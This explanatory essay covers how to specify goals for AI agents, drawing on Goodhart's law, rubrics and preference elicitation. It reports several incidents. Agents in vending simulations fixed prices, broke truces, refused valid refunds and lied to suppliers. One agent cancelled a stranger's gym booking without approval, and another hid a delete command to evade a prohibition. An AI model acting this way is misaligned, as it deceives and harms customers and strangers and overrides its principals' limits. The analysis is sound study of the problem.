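The longer formula has its own condition, utility independence, which means that her attitude to gambles over the number of friends must not depend on how rested she is. That fails if she wants all five friends when she is rested and one close friend when she is tired, because an extra friend then improves one Saturday and spoils another. More general formulas exist, but they require asking her more questions.

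Keeney notes that the additive formula can be a good approximation even where its conditions fail. If every plan the agent is considering includes at least three hours of rest, the way exhaustion spoils company hardly matters, and simple addition may rank the plans correctly. The formula is riskier when the agent can search widely and return a plan the principal never imagined when she answered the questions.

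The shop has an easier time. Tea and kettles may sell better together, but the dollars from each still add up at the till.

### What happens to the attributes nobody lists

The principal in the first section had slept badly all week and never thought to mention rest. Without the row for rest, the lake scores 0.52 and the café 0.50, so her agent books the lake.

Leaving something out is one of several ways a measure can mislead, which are often grouped under Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, attendance may have been a good guide to how much the principal enjoyed her past Saturdays, because her friends turn up for plans they like. But an agent that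 aims at attendance can raise it by inviting people she barely knows, and attendance is then no longer much of a guide to her enjoyment.

A proxy can also fail when it contains only things that she truly wants. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the source of the model with *L* attributes of which the objective includes *J*. Their proof rests on four main assumptions:

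- The principal always prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The agent's objective rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the others.
- The agent keeps going until it cannot raise its objective any further.

If the agent settles on a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

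Suppose the principal has nine hours to divide among activities, friends and rest, and the true value of her day is

*V = √activities + √friends + √rest*

The square roots mean each extra hour of anything adds less than the hour before. Her plan begins with 2 hours of activities, 2 with friends and 5 of rest, but the agent's proxy leaves out rest.

| Activities | Friends | Rest | Proxy | True value |
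|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The agent finishes with 4.5 hours of activities, 4.5 hours with friends and no rest. This raises the proxy from 2.83 to 4.24 but lowers the true value from 5.06 to 4.24. If the agent moves hours out of rest gradually, the day improves until there are three hours of each, which is the best possible split, and then gets worse. The principal is worse off than at the start only once she has less than about 1.3 hours of rest. Taking the last hour of rest raises the proxy by 0.24 and lowers the true value by 0.76.

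Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. True utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

In the nine-hour example, the principal loses only about 16% of the day's value, because rest cannot fall below zero. Roughly speaking, her losses can be unlimited only if changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes her worse off, and at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low. Her bank balance might be such an attribute if the agent can borrow in her name and the objective leaves out cost.

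The assumptions also may not hold on a real Saturday. Attributes don't always compete. A lazy afternoon at the lake provides company and rest in the same hour, so an agent that maximises company might protect her rest by accident. An agent that books the best of six plans is also far from maximising every minute. And the principal can deliberately break the third assumption by specifying that three hours of activities are enough, so that the agent gains nothing by scheduling a fourth.

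Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. This prevents the harm, but it also keeps the agent from improving the day, because rest stays at five hours and the other four are already divided evenly between activities and friends. The agent also can't easily protect attributes that nobody has told it about. The second remedy is for the principal to revise the objective as things change. At the start, an extra hour of activities or friends is worth more to her than an hour of rest, so pursuing a proxy that omits rest improves her day until the plan reaches three hours of each. After that, she has to stop the agent or add rest to the list. This works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the plan slowly enough for her to react.

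Making the list longer helps, but perhaps only up to a point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. They count how many bits of information such an objective contains about what its designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless that number is impractically large. An agent that acts at random is safe in this model, because causing a catastrophe takes great competence. With the right limit on its capabilities, an agent with a flawed objective can even be valuable, much as the nine-hour plan was at its best partway through.

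Marklund and colleagues write about superintelligent systems, such as an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that books bowling alleys is far from meeting their conditions. Their argument is still relevant to the choice of format because it applies to objectives that engineers write as code, that a system learns from people's choices, or that come from a written constitution, so putting an objective into words does not by itself solve the problem.

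### Scoring a plan against a rubric

One alternative to a formula is a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached, like the ones teachers use to mark essays. The agent gives its draft plan and the rubric to a language model, which acts as a judge and awards the points. A rubric for the Saturday might contain four criteria:

- At least four friends can come, including Tom (3 points).
- Nobody has to spend more than $40 (2 points).
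- There is somewhere to talk without shouting (2 points).
- If the day includes anything strenuous, two free hours follow it (3 points).

The rubric solves some of the formula's problems. "Somewhere to talk without shouting" would be awkward to put on a numerical scale, but a language model can make a reasonable guess about whether a bowling alley on a Saturday night would be quiet enough. The criterion about strenuous activities makes the value of rest depend on what else is in the plan, which simple addition cannot do. The principal can also read the whole rubric in a few seconds and notice that it doesn't mention travel.

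It is still a list with weights, however. Giving one criterion three points and another two sets a tradeoff between them, and if the agent chose the points, it has guessed at her preferences. The judge also scores a description of the day rather than the day itself. If the agent writes fifty drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to keep one that the judge has overrated, perhaps because the draft calls a noisy restaurant "lively". This can happen even if the agent never tries to mislead. It is Goodhart's law again, and the problem grows with the number of drafts.

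The principal could try to cover the gaps with a final criterion, such as "she would enjoy the day overall (5 points)". But she has not defined enjoyment, so those five points depend on the judge's own idea of it.

### Leaving the instruction vague

If the judge's idea of enjoyment is good enough to fill the gaps in a rubric, the principal might not need the rubric. She could ask for a fun Saturday and let the model interpret "fun". Yang and colleagues expect people to delegate to agents in roughly this way, and they mention an OpenAI agent from July 2025 that could plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. Users don't have to define a Japanese breakfast for a model that has learned from many recipes.

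The argument for leaving a request like "arrange a fun Saturday" vague is that a language model has already learned a great deal from its training text about what people like the user enjoy. It can allow for lunch, bad weather and the last train home without being told to. A short list of goals might even make the plan worse if the model treats the list as complete. If the objective includes only activities and friends, the agent has a reason to cut the user's rest, which it would not have if it were simply asked for a fun Saturday.

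The model has learned mostly about people in general. Suppose seven in ten people who ask for a fun Saturday would rate karaoke 8 out of 10, the other three would rate it 2, and all of them would rate bowling 6. Karaoke averages 6.2, so it is the better choice for a stranger. If the principal is among the three, she gets a 2 instead of a 6. An agent that knew which group each person belonged to could average 7.4, but an agent can't find out which group she is in by learning more about karaoke's popularity.

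A vague instruction also leaves more room for habits that the model picked up in training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared describing a preference in plain words with training on an explicit utility function. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play short economic games for points. In one game, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before responding. Under one set of payoffs, if the first player cooperates, the second earns 45 points by cooperating and 90 by defecting. GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of sessions, compared with only 15% of people in an earlier experiment, and its choices barely changed when the payoffs changed.

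Lu and colleagues then added a description to the prompt, presenting the agent as either purely self-interested or balancing self-interest with a moral rule. The prompt contained no formula or weights. The agent still cooperated a great deal, and its response to the payoffs still did not match either description.

Next they trained two versions of GPT-4o on explicit utility functions. The "rational" version was supposed to maximise its own expected points. The "moral" version was supposed to maximise

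*(1 − κ) × own expected points + κ × own points if the other player acted the same way*

with κ, the weight on the moral rule, set at 0.5. For each version, Lu and colleagues generated 400 games with different payoffs, calculated the best strategy, and trained the model on the worked solutions.

After a partner had cooperated, the original model cooperated 98% of the time on average, the moral version 89%, and the rational version never. But the rational version always cooperated when it moved first, which was a mistake given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from how each version played, and found it was 0.05 for the original model. Training raised it to 0.41 in the moral version, fairly close to the target of 0.5, but also raised it to 0.17 in the rational version, further from the target of 0. The rational version's estimated reluctance to earn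 more than the other player did move toward its target of 0, falling from 0.61 to 0.22.

In another test, the agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. One prompt implicitly encouraged the sellers to keep prices high, and another emphasised competition. Prices differed most between the two prompts for the original model and least for the moral version. An explicit objective may therefore make an agent less sensitive to the wording of its instructions, which would help a shop owner who doesn't write them carefully.

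Plain instructions might still work despite these results. GPT-4o is an old model, the descriptions were short, and Lu and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts might have produced the desired behaviour. They also tried two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which played much like self-interested agents without any extra training. In the game above, the same instructions led to almost constant cooperation from one model and almost none from the others. A principal who gives a vague instruction is relying on the default behaviour of whichever model receives it, and that behaviour may change when its developer releases a new model.

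Training an agent on a utility function also requires someone to supply the function. Economists can write a self-interested player's goal in one line, but nobody can do that for the Saturday. An agent trained on the nine-hour proxy would deprive the principal of rest more reliably than one given only the word "fun". For a single day out, she will probably do better to keep the goal loose and add a few facts that a model could not guess, such as that she is exhausted, Tom has only $20 to spend and she hates karaoke. The shop owner has more reason to write down numbers, since a model's general knowledge of shops doesn't include how much this owner can afford to lose.

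## What a measurable goal leaves unsaid

The shop in Anthropic's office had a measurable goal and lost money anyway. In 2026, agents in simulated shops made plenty of money, partly by fixing prices and refusing refunds. The problems in both cases came from what the instruction to make a profit left out, not from any difficulty in measuring profit.

### A shop that was too generous

The agent in the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, was Claude Sonnet 3.7. One customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent could have made up to $85, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic reports that the agent raised a price because of high demand only once. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. The shop's steepest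 loss came when the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

The agent also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. On a hypothetical $3.00 drink that cost the shop $2.00, this discount would cut the profit from $1.00 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It still agreed to bad deals when customers asked, even though it could evidently recognise one when somebody raised the subject.

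For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose, its delivery estimates got longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

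Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the boss, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up revenue entirely. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the boss's management.

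Anthropic changed several things at once, and its employees were also getting tired of asking for deals, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. Anthropic still suspects that training the models to be helpful causes many of the remaining problems, and it compares their business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The friendly shopkeeper also came close to breaking the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Its instructions didn't cover onion contracts or wages, and few owners would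 have thought to include them.

### Price floors and refused refunds

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop, also runs Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI model manages a simulated vending business for a simulated year. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with the company on a study of 20 commercial models, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Each agent started with $500 and a few chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, and others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit. They didn't tell them to cut legal or ethical corners, but they didn't prohibit it either.

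Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation or by inventing company policies. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up after one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. The simulation charged agents for the text they processed, so thinking about a complaint cost money. According to Soltes, the agents' reasoning logs show that some went from weighing each refund to dismissing most requests, often without reading them properly. This would look like an efficiency gain in the accounts.

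Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) presents a more mixed picture. It examines 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, involving 13 models. Soltes and Jung drew on the same collection of emails, so the two studies are not independent.

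Li and colleagues had a language model classify each email, and they checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, and 12.6% of the emails did. With judges from two other model families, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6, writing as "Charlie Downs", invited a rival to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

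About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, most often about something the sender had supposedly done, such as sending a payment. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments with their banking tool. In 73% of those cases, the agent had read its ledger within the previous simulated day and got the claim wrong anyway. That looks at least as much like carelessness as fraud. Li and colleagues could read some of the agents' reasoning for 218 misaligned emails. They found explicit confirmation of bad intent in 33, mostly cases of collusion, but in none of the 131 false claims. They saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some bad intent, but Soltes's description fits the price-fixing much better than the false claims.

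In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a contest between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

A simple example shows why an agent that maximizes only profit might do both. Suppose the three shops sell 90 drinks a day between them, and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each shop sells 30 drinks and makes a profit of $19.50. If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If the others match it the next day, each makes $19.20. The shop that broke the agreement gains $38.10 on the first day and then loses only 30 cents a day, unless the price war continues.

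Dagens, which also retells the TechCrunch report, counts the agreements that each model broke, and a summary on TechFeed gives the final balances.

| Model | Price agreements broken | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | about $3,200 |

Opus 5 offered rivals truces that it already planned to break, ignored valid refund requests, and told suppliers about cheaper quotes that did not exist. The rivals complained to a simulated management, which never intervened. Dagens credits Opus 5 with winning on a balance of $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as the model's average over five runs without competitors. In the contest, the model that broke the most agreements came second, though one contest is not enough to show whether treachery increases profit.

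The number of broken agreements is also an odd measure of misconduct. Customers lose from a price floor and gain when a seller undercuts it, and competition law prohibits the agreement itself. Proposing an agreement in order to break it is dishonest toward the rival, but a real shop owner would face more legal risk for proposing it than for breaking it.

### When the task includes an ethical goal

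An owner could try to prevent all this by making ethics part of the task. Anthropic tested how well AI agents keep to such goals when several of them divide the work, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). The researchers set up 12 simulated consulting and software tasks in which business targets could conflict with ethical goals. In one, called "Loan Profit", a lender could earn more by charging higher rates to borrowers with weaker credit. The researchers cited a real case of alleged discriminatory lending that Countrywide Financial settled for $335 million.

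On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. An organisation of agents running on the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Neither result would satisfy a lender who wanted to make money fairly. Agents with narrow duties, such as preparing financial projections, sometimes focused on those duties at the expense of the wider ethical goal, and some went ahead without acting on other agents' ethical objections.

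A shop owner who has one agent setting prices and another handling complaints could have the same problem, because a sentence about fairness in the overall plan may have little effect on either job. The result probably also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 showed smaller ethics gaps than Opus 4.1 across the consulting tasks that agents carried out by email.

### A place on the waiting list

In a well-known Australian case, a man named Andrew asked an AI agent to book gym classes for him. Within minutes, the agent found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. Schneier (2026) quotes the report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News in *AI Genie in the Wild*. The agent used OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, and Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

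Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* reports that when he asked the agent to put the other person back, it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back".

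Andrew's goal was as measurable as profit, since a place on a waiting list is a whole number and lower is better. He did not mention that other people held the other places. When an agent neglects its principal's rest, she can correct the objective next time, but here the loss fell on a stranger who had no say in the request. Andrew had also asked only whether the move was possible, and the agent carried out part of it.

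The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, treated the case as an example of goal misalignment. It noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the method and that the agent could not undo it. TechRadar's AI editor responded by adding a sentence to his own prompts that tells agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone, and ask before doing anything irreversible. If Andrew's agent had followed that instruction, it would not have exploited either flaw.

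### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Nobody would need to tell a human assistant that. Contracts between people are also incomplete, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these contracts work because institutions outside them supply the implied terms described in the first section.

Suppose a shop owner hires a human manager whose contract only requires running the shop at a profit. Competition law prohibits price-fixing even if the contract doesn't mention it. If the owner and manager later disagree about something the contract doesn't cover, a court may decide what they would reasonably have meant. Custom governs much of the rest, because customers can stop coming and suppliers can refuse credit over conduct that would never reach a court. A manager who expects all this follows many rules that aren't in the contract.

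Part of this is a calculation:

*expected gain = extra profit − chance of a penalty × size of the penalty*

If joining a cartel would bring in an extra $2,000 a year but carry a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, it would lose $3,000 on average. With no chance of a fine, it would gain $2,000. Custom and conscience matter because most managers never make this calculation. A manager who relied only on the calculation would join as soon as the chance of a fine fell below 2%.

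Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs a way to do what people do without thinking, which is to count it against an action that the community treats it as wrong. Knowing what people treat as wrong is no longer the main obstacle, since a language model can usually explain the objection to jumping a queue or joining a cartel. In the onion case, the agents cancelled the contract as soon as somebody mentioned the law. They had not thought to check beforehand, but a human trader might not have heard of that law either. Ignorance is a much less likely explanation in the waiting list case. An agent may be able to state an unwritten rule and still give it too little weight when the rule conflicts with its goal.

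### What simulated shops can show

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the July result does not prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. A model might also treat the simulation as a game. People who would never cheat a customer will bluff at poker, where bluffing is accepted. The wording may encourage this, since at least one version of the Vending-Bench prompt included the instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the model's bank balance. That is stronger than the office shop's instruction to generate profits, though it is not a request to collude.

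Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in both settings, which allows a rough comparison. In Anthropic's office, it was still too eager to please. In Vending-Bench Arena, Li and colleagues found that it sent an appreciable number of emails containing false claims, manipulation and collusion. The two shops differed in prompts, tools and customers, so the comparison cannot show why its conduct differed, but it suggests that a model's conduct in one setting is a poor guide to its conduct in another. Similarly, TechFeed notes that days before reports of the July contest appeared, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

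Simulations are better at showing what an agent might do than how often a deployed one would do it. The gym case shows that an agent can harm a stranger outside a test, even without rivals or a demand for maximum profit. But it is a single case that made the news because it was strange, and there is no count of the gym bookings that went normally. Records from ordinary deployments would be more useful for estimating how often agents cause harm. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and was monitoring the agents that ran them for misbehaviour.

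### The goal, the model or the missing penalties

The goal alone doesn't explain the misconduct, because models with the same goal behaved differently. In Li and colleagues' study, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, although every model sent at least one such email in half or more of its runs. In other simulations that Andon Labs describes in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

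It is also unclear whether honest models have to earn less. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was better aligned than several earlier Claude models but did much worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive version with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. It cites Sam Altman, who is not a neutral judge because he heads OpenAI, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. Li and colleagues found no relationship between how much a model earned when it ran a shop alone and how often it sent misaligned emails.

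The wording of the goal still matters. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compares two prompts for agents that set prices in a simulated market. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.554 on average and had a profit gain of 0.202. On this measure, 0 usually means the profit of ordinary competition and 1 means that of a monopoly. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, the average price fell to $1.474 and the profit gain to 0.000. Whoever wrote that instruction had to anticipate collusion, because the goal of maximising profit did not mention it.

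Prohibitions can also have gaps. A Bloomberg column published by Mint (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to clear out temporary files without using the "delete" command. The agent hid the command inside a testing tool and ran it from there. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

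Penalties are the hardest part of the human system to copy. An AI agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law and the economics of the principal-agent problem to AI, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the supervising manager responsible, but a manager who has to check every decision loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

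All three explanations have some truth in them, but the model and the brief are the easiest for a shop owner to change. She can choose a model with a better record and write down the limits she cares about most, while penalties depend on lawmakers and courts. This assumes that she wants the limits. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes research by Köbis and colleagues that included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People were significantly more likely to cheat when they could leave the act to an AI agent, especially when they only had to set a high-level goal and never had to ask for anything dishonest. Some owners who say only "maximize profit" may have left out the limits on purpose.

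## How interviews and choices show what someone wants

An owner who left out a limit on purpose is unlikely to supply it when an agent asks. But most omissions are probably innocent, like the Saturday principal's failure to mention rest, and an agent can try to fix those before it acts. It can ask her questions to learn her stated preferences (what she says she wants), or study her past choices to infer her revealed preferences (what those choices imply she wants). Both methods are called elicitation.

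Interviews and choices can give conflicting evidence. She may tell her agent that she loves trying new restaurants even though she went to the same noodle bar on nine of her last ten evenings out. The agent can't assume that her choices are the better evidence, because the noodle bar may be the only place Tom can afford.

### An interview, step by step

A language model can interview someone by thinking up one question after another. A more careful procedure has six steps:

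1. The agent writes down several guesses about what the principal wants and gives each a probability.
2. It thinks up some candidate questions, predicts how she would answer them if each guess were right, and asks the one that should tell it most.
3. It raises the probability of the guesses that fit her answer and lowers or discards the others.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until another answer would not be worth her time.
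5. It writes a brief from what it has learned.
6. She reads the brief and corrects it, ideally after seeing what the agent would do with it.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) automated the first three steps. The third was harder than it looks because GPT-4o regularly proposed guesses that contradicted the other party's earlier answers, and it settled on an answer too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer. BED-LLM therefore checks every guess against all earlier answers and discards any guess that contradicts one. If the principal has ruled out anything strenuous, for example, it discards a day of climbing, however often the model suggests it.

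### How much a question can tell

For the second step, the agent needs a way to compare questions before it has heard the answers. The usual measure is expected information gain:

*information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if a guess is right)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that the agent can already predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. For a question with two possible answers, which have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

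*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

The first term in the formula for information gain is how unpredictable her answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would be if the agent knew what she wanted, averaged over the agent's guesses and weighted by their probabilities. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to want an active day or quiet company, and it considers asking whether she would rather be outdoors or indoors. It expects her to say "outdoors" with probability 0.9 if she wants an active day and 0.2 if she wants quiet company. The overall probability of "outdoors" is therefore 0.55, which gives her answer an entropy of 0.993 bits. If the agent already knew what she wanted, the entropy would be 0.469 bits for an active day and 0.722 bits for quiet company, an average of 0.595. The question should therefore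 yield about 0.40 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine which she wants.

| Question | First answer if she wants an active day | First answer if she wants quiet company | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors or indoors? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 bits |
| Would you like to enjoy yourself, yes or no? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start at ten or at eleven? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Everybody gives the same answer to the second question, so asking it doesn't help the agent choose between its two guesses. The third question doesn't help either, even though the agent can't predict her answer, because the answer is unrelated to the guesses. The agent may still need that answer to book a table. Choudhury and colleagues give an example from the game 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly useless, because a player who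 knew who it was would still be unsure of the answer.

If the principal says "outdoors", the probability that she wants an active day rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If she says "indoors", it falls to 0.11. After "outdoors", a second question that separates the guesses equally well would yield only about 0.26 bits, because less uncertainty remains. In tests on 20 Questions, choosing questions by expected information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the model ask questions without that criterion.

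A person planning a Saturday may ignore a question that takes effort to answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which studies group preferences, adjusts a question's information gain for the chance that people respond. If the principal answers only half of her agent's long questions, a long question that would yield 0.40 bits if answered is worth 0.20 bits on average. A shorter question that yields 0.26 bits is better if she always answers it.

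Information can also be useless for the decision at hand. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a different measure, the value of information:

*value of asking = expected value of the best plan after the answer − value of the best plan now*

Suppose the principal would rate a day's climbing 9 out of 10 if she wants activity and 3 if she wants quiet company, and would rate a café 4 and 8. Before the agent asks anything, each plan has an average rating of 6. If the agent asks about the outdoors and then picks the better plan, the average rises to 7.75, so the question is worth 1.75 points. Now add a picnic that she would rate 8 in either case. The same question still yields 0.40 bits of information, but it is worth 0 points because the agent should book the picnic whatever she answers.

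The agent can also use the value of information in the fourth step, by stopping when the best remaining question is worth less than the trouble of answering it. In practice, it has to estimate both. A shop owner setting up an agent that will run for a year should put up with many more questions than someone planning one afternoon.

### Early interviews by language models

In the early work on such interviews, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) simply told a language model to ask questions that took earlier answers into account, without any of these calculations. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* compares three styles of question: examples the model made up for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine; yes-or-no questions; and open-ended questions, such as what the person does in their free time and why.

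Each participant had five minutes. Afterward, the participant judged a set of new cases, and a model that had read the conversation judged the same cases separately. Li and colleagues measured how often the two agreed. One task was to predict which of 16 magazine and newspaper articles the participant would like. Another was to predict in which of 28 scenarios the participant thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and a third was about validating email addresses. For comparison, other participants either wrote a prompt or labelled examples that the researchers' system selected from a fixed pool.

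Open-ended questions gave better predictions than either alternative for articles and email addresses, but only matched written prompts for the stolen bread. People also reported that answering took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples, and that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. In the paper's illustration of this, a reader writes that he likes articles about science, particularly AI, and dislikes finance. When a model asks about his hobbies, he mentions that he plays tennis and reads a lot about it.

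Unrestricted conversation worked less well in early trials. The model repeated itself, became incoherent or strayed from the task by focusing too much on the latest answer, so the researchers limited it to one type of question at a time. The first version of the work, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), claimed only that the method was "(sometimes)" more accurate than the alternatives. It also suggested that later systems should explicitly represent their uncertainty when choosing questions, as BED-LLM now does.

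### Learning what to ask when few questions are allowed

M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions instead of calculating the value of each one. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, received the request and could ask about what was missing. A second model, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what the first model asked. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the first model's final description.

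When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it had to guess without asking anything, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share, 13.6% and 14.8%, so the improvement came almost entirely from asking better questions. Trained assistants that could decide when to stop asking tended to stop too early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

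The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.81 questions on average, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and the images were closer to the originals. A round took 440 seconds instead of 534. However, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and each exchange involved so many more words that people read and wrote more in total.

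This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a few questions well, at least for one task and compared with its own untrained version. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout and still left out details that mattered. The Saturday principal has no photograph of her ideal day, and she may form some of her preferences on the spot as she answers. The researchers also measured how similar the result was to the original image, not whether anybody liked it.

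### Interviews about taste

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, studied people's taste in photographs, which is closer to fun. Thirty people in Japan, all in their twenties and 25 of them men, rated 300 photographs for beauty on a scale from 1 to 5. Each then answered 35 typed questions from an AI interviewer. Fifteen questions were about the subjects and stories they liked in pictures, ten were about their emotional and physical reactions, and ten were about their likes and dislikes outside art. A second AI agent analysed the answers as they came in and suggested what to explore next.

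The final system combined an image-recognition model trained on the person's own ratings with a language model. The language model used the interview to propose features that might matter to that person, then scored each photograph on those features. On 45 photographs the system had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the image-recognition model alone. This 2.3% improvement was small but statistically significant. The improvement was larger for the photographs people loved most. In the 59 cases where someone gave a 5, the error fell by an average of 21%.

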